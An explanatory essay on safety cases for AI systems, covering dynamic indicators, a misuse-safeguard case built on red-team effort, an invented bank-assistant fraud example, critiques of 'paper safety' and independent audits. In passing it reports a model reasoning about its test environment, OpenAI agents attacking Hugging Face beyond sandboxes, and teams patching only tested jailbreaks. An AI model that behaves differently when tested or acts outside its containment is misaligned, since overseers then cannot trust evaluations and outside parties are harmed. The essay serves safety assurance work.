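Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes. The argument about the surrounding system should address whether a doctor will notice that a summary has left out an allergy. The hospital could test this by deliberately leaving details out of practice summaries and counting how many omissions the doctors catch. Evidence that the model refuses to help with weapons belongs in the last argument and doesn't show whether doctors will catch omissions.

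Templates can make such cases easier to write and compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence into types that developers can combine into reusable structures. One structure is for tasks with no agreed right answer, where a developer may only be able to argue that an AI system is no worse than the system it replaces. Often nobody certified the older system either, and the argument, like Waymo's crash comparisons, depends on the quality of the baseline.

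Lee and colleagues also point out that the organisation responsible for a system may not control the model inside it. If the hospital rents its model from a developer who updates it without notice, the evidence in its safety case may describe a model the hospital no longer uses.

### Revising the case between reviews

Aircraft software stays the same after certification, so its safety case can too, but AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, which Cârlan and colleagues published in December 2024, proposes a management system for semi-automated revision of the case as the model changes. Lee and colleagues describe the system as linking claims to live measurements through "Checkable Safety Arguments" and SPIs, the indicators whose violation casts doubt on a claim. The paper's worked example concerns cyberattacks.

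In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it completes only 6% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, below the claim's threshold of 10%. Four months after release, outside programmers publish tools that help the model plan long tasks, and its score with those tools is 14%. The software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the model is safe to offer.

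People then have to decide what to do. They can restrict the model the same day, but to restore full access they need a new argument, because the old one depended on an inability the model no longer has. They could add safeguards and test how well these hold, which would turn the inability case into a control case with different indicators. If the next scheduled review was two months away, the threshold kept them from relying on a false claim until then.

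A safety case that uses indicators as evidence needs precise records. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao stores each safety claim as a small data structure containing the property, the metric, its value, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. The structure also includes a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact model tested. Changing the model changes the hash, so nobody can attach an old result to the new model by mistake. Before each release, a program checks the values against a written policy and blocks the release if any value is too low, for example if the jailbreak resistance score is not above 0.95.

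Zhao also suggests rules for combining results, and one of them shows how automation can hide an assumption. If two models vote on an answer and are 80% and 60% accurate under attack, the rule uses the lower figure, 60%, as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the 20% of questions one model gets wrong don't overlap with the 40% the other gets wrong, both are right on only 40%. The estimate is then too high if the pair needs both votes.

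Automatically blocking a launch when a score misses a threshold makes the metric a target. A team that misses the threshold with a score of 0.94 the day before a launch may fix only the jailbreaks in the test.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published example of a control case. In it, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices (people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards, the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

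The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts chose as representative. It records how much time each tester spends and how many useful answers they get. The deployed safeguards include account bans, but constant bans would slow the tests down. The developer therefore lets testers continue after an offence that would have got them banned and adds a time penalty, which a second team estimates separately. The resulting curve shows how much extra time the safeguards add for someone who wants a given number of answers.

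Time matters because most people give up eventually. The developer asks experts how many people attempt this kind of harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The model's contribution is then

added risk = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance of success with no model),

where each chance is an average over how long people keep trying.

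The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and each of them has a 1% chance of success if they persist for long enough:

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 2% | 0.02 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 10 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Model with safeguards | 30 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
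| Same model, after someone finds a quicker way past the safeguards | 15 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

If the developer has set its limit at 0.05 added successes a year, it can release the model with safeguards but not without them. The last row shows why testing needs to continue after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses and follows what others discover. When it finds that evasion takes 5 weeks instead of 20, the developer puts the new figure into the same formula and learns that the risk is now well above the limit.

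Under this plan, the developer must correct the problem within a month of forecasting that the risk will exceed the limit, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and total failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices still needed time to make progress. The argument fails for any harm that someone could cause within days or with a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

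The whole case comes down to a few claims, which rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim, simplified | Main support |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | experts' reading of capability tests |
| The red-team results give a cautious forecast of risk a month ahead | tests and expert judgement |
| The forecast is below the limit | calculation |
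| The developer will correct problems within a month | the developer's own policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | the developer's own policy, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

The last two claims are weaker than the rest because a company may fail to carry out its policy, as Anthropic's 11-month gap in the use of its biological weapons classifiers shows. To get indicators for both claims, the developer could monitor the share of conversations that pass through each safeguard and time itself in drills, which Clymer and colleagues recommend in a footnote.

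They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them cautious. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. For example, the simulation assumes that news of a way past the safeguards doesn't lead more people to try. To make that assumption cautious, a developer would have to guess how many more people would try.

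Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. METR has since observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, so a developer in late 2026 would need new evidence for that claim.

The design includes a good defence against Goodhart's law. Apart from routine repairs of known weaknesses, the developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, so the tests remain a fair measure of how well the safeguards work. The developer also pays the testers well for getting past the safeguards and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

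### An illustrative case from objective to review date

The example in this part, including its figures, is invented. A bank offers a million customers an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that reads their mail and pays their bills. Criminals will send the assistant fraudulent payment requests. The bank's safety objective is that customers who use the assistant should face no significant additional risk of fraud.

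To turn this into a number, the bank starts from the risk that customers already run. People who pay their own bills lose money to a fraudulent request at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The bank decides that a tenth of that is the most it could call insignificant, which allows an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A customer receives two fraudulent requests a year on average, so each request may succeed no more than

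0.0001 ÷ 2 = 1 time in 20,000.

The assistant asks the customer to approve any payment to someone new. In trials, customers wrongly approved 1 in 20 of the fraudulent payments that the assistant had put to them. The assistant itself may therefore fall for no more than

(1 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 20) = 1 request in 1,000.

The bank can now write its claims and attach an indicator to each one:

| Claim | Indicator, measured monthly | Threshold | Response |
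|---|---|---|---|
| The added risk is at most 1 in 10,000 a year | frauds that succeed through the assistant | 16 | customers must confirm every payment by phone |
| The assistant falls for at most 1 request in 1,000 | successes among 3,000 fake requests sent to test accounts | 8 | the assistant stops preparing payments to anyone new |
| Customers wrongly approve at most 1 in 20 | approvals in drills with 600 volunteers | 43 | the bank holds new payments for a day |
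| Every payment to someone new goes to the customer | payments that skipped approval | 1 | the bank switches off payments at once |
| Customers receive about two fraudulent requests a year | requests per customer, as a yearly rate | 3 | the bank recalculates the other limits within a week |

Each of the first three indicators would reach its threshold by chance in about one month out of 80 if the risk were exactly as high as its claim permits. The fourth threshold makes no allowance for chance, because a single payment made without approval proves the claim false.

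The case takes effect on 1 March, with a full review on 1 September. The bank brings the review forward if an indicator reaches its threshold. It also does so if the model's developer releases a new version, because the test results apply only to the old one. An employee outside the payments team has to sign any change to a threshold.

Suppose that in May there are 20 successful frauds, while the assistant has fallen for only two of the 3,000 fake requests and the other indicators look normal. The top claim has failed although the claims beneath it seem to hold, so the argument has a gap. The bank immediately starts confirming payments by phone. Its investigators then find that the successful requests imitated companies the customers already paid, whereas all the fake ones had come from strangers. The bank writes new fake requests, repairs the assistant and adds a claim about existing payees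 to the safety case. The bank could detect the problem within a month because the lagging indicator covered a million customers and a fairly common harm. It could not rely on such an indicator to detect the risk of a rare catastrophe that quickly.

### What 3,000 failed attempts establish

Before launching the assistant, the bank hires a red team to try to get fraudulent payments past it. The team makes 3,000 attempts, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, if the attempts are independent and resemble real fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 request in 1,000 would succeed, which is just enough to support the second claim.

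But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If 30 testers made 100 attempts each, and each tester mostly tried variations on one idea, the bank has tested closer to 30 ideas than 3,000. With 30 independent trials, the upper bound is about 10%, which is 100 times too high to support the claim.

Real criminals also learn from their failures and tell others what works. Suppose that 1 fraudulent request in 100,000 happens to use an approach that the assistant can't recognise. The red team would miss it 97% of the time, since 3,000 attempts are so few. The bank's customers receive two million fraudulent requests a year, however, so there is an 81% chance that at least one such request gets past the assistant in the first month. If a payment follows, the sender notices the money arriving and uses the approach again. Once every criminal has copied it, half of all requests might fool the assistant,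 and the share of customers defrauded each year would be

2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5%,

or 500 times the limit. The 3,000 attempts gave a fair picture of the assistant on the day of the test, but the success rate was never a fixed property of the assistant. It depended on what criminals knew.

This is a reason to measure effort, as Clymer and colleagues do, instead of only counting failures. Testers who work for months can build on each other's discoveries, as attackers do. Measuring effort doesn't remove the problem, because a shared discovery still reduces the effort everyone needs at once. Last month's estimate can suddenly become useless, and the developer depends on its red team hearing about the discovery soon after the attackers do.

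### Cases that start too late

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want safety cases to succeed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), co-written by a researcher who led the work on the BIG argument, says that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name but not enough of its substance. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases instead rest on testers finding nothing wrong with the finished model.

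Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would record decisions such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons through its training data. It would also list each hazard, what the developer did about it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

Lee and colleagues help explain why AI developers rely so heavily on tests. Engineers specify what an engine should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. However, a safety case that starts at release is too late to address harm that occurs before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated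 test environments) alone to contain its most capable models.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, one stage of training, in which it called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

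### Cases written to pass

A team writing a safety case knows what conclusion it is supposed to reach, so confirmation bias is likely. The team will notice supporting evidence sooner than contrary evidence, and may stop looking once the case seems complete. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. The official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, cited by Habli and colleagues, warned that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise.

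The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that writing safety cases harms how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to the versions AI researchers have written so far. This is a fair description of good practice, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will still want the case to come out in its favour, however early the team began writing it.

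One way to counter the bias is to have a second team write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, and to review it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that a well-argued risk case would fail to expose mistakes. In the bank's example, a second team assigned to defraud the assistant might have asked much earlier why all the fake requests came from strangers.

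Indicators help in a safety case if the developer sets their thresholds in advance, but they can also make a weak case look rigorous. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. The developer should use that argument to explain why the measurement is a good proxy for the risk.

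Developers can game reviewers as well as tests. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules and conclude that rules can have loopholes, while a subjective review may let an inadequate safety case through. Rules are also easier for outsiders to check because they are public and usually clear, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. But a safety case can address a danger that nobody had thought of when the rules were written, and it requires the developer, who knows the model best, to explain why it is safe.

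### Independent audit

The usual answer to these problems is to have somebody else check the safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety claims, with access to confidential information about the companies' models, records and staff. The auditors would choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's, which would make it harder for a company to prepare for the tests in advance. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally.

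Such audits could provide four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

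An audit can go out of date as quickly as the safety case it examines. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, such as a model's behaviour, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. Things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture, would get a thorough check at regular intervals. In the bank example, the auditor's finding on the second claim would lapse when the model was replaced by a new version, but the finding on customers' approvals would remain valid.

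Auditors have incentives too, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that prevent such shopping around, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports give some idea of what outsiders can currently do. METR could publicly criticize the company's reasoning but could not stop a release. An auditor with deeper access could check more of the measurements, though outsiders would still have to trust the auditor's account of anything that stayed confidential.
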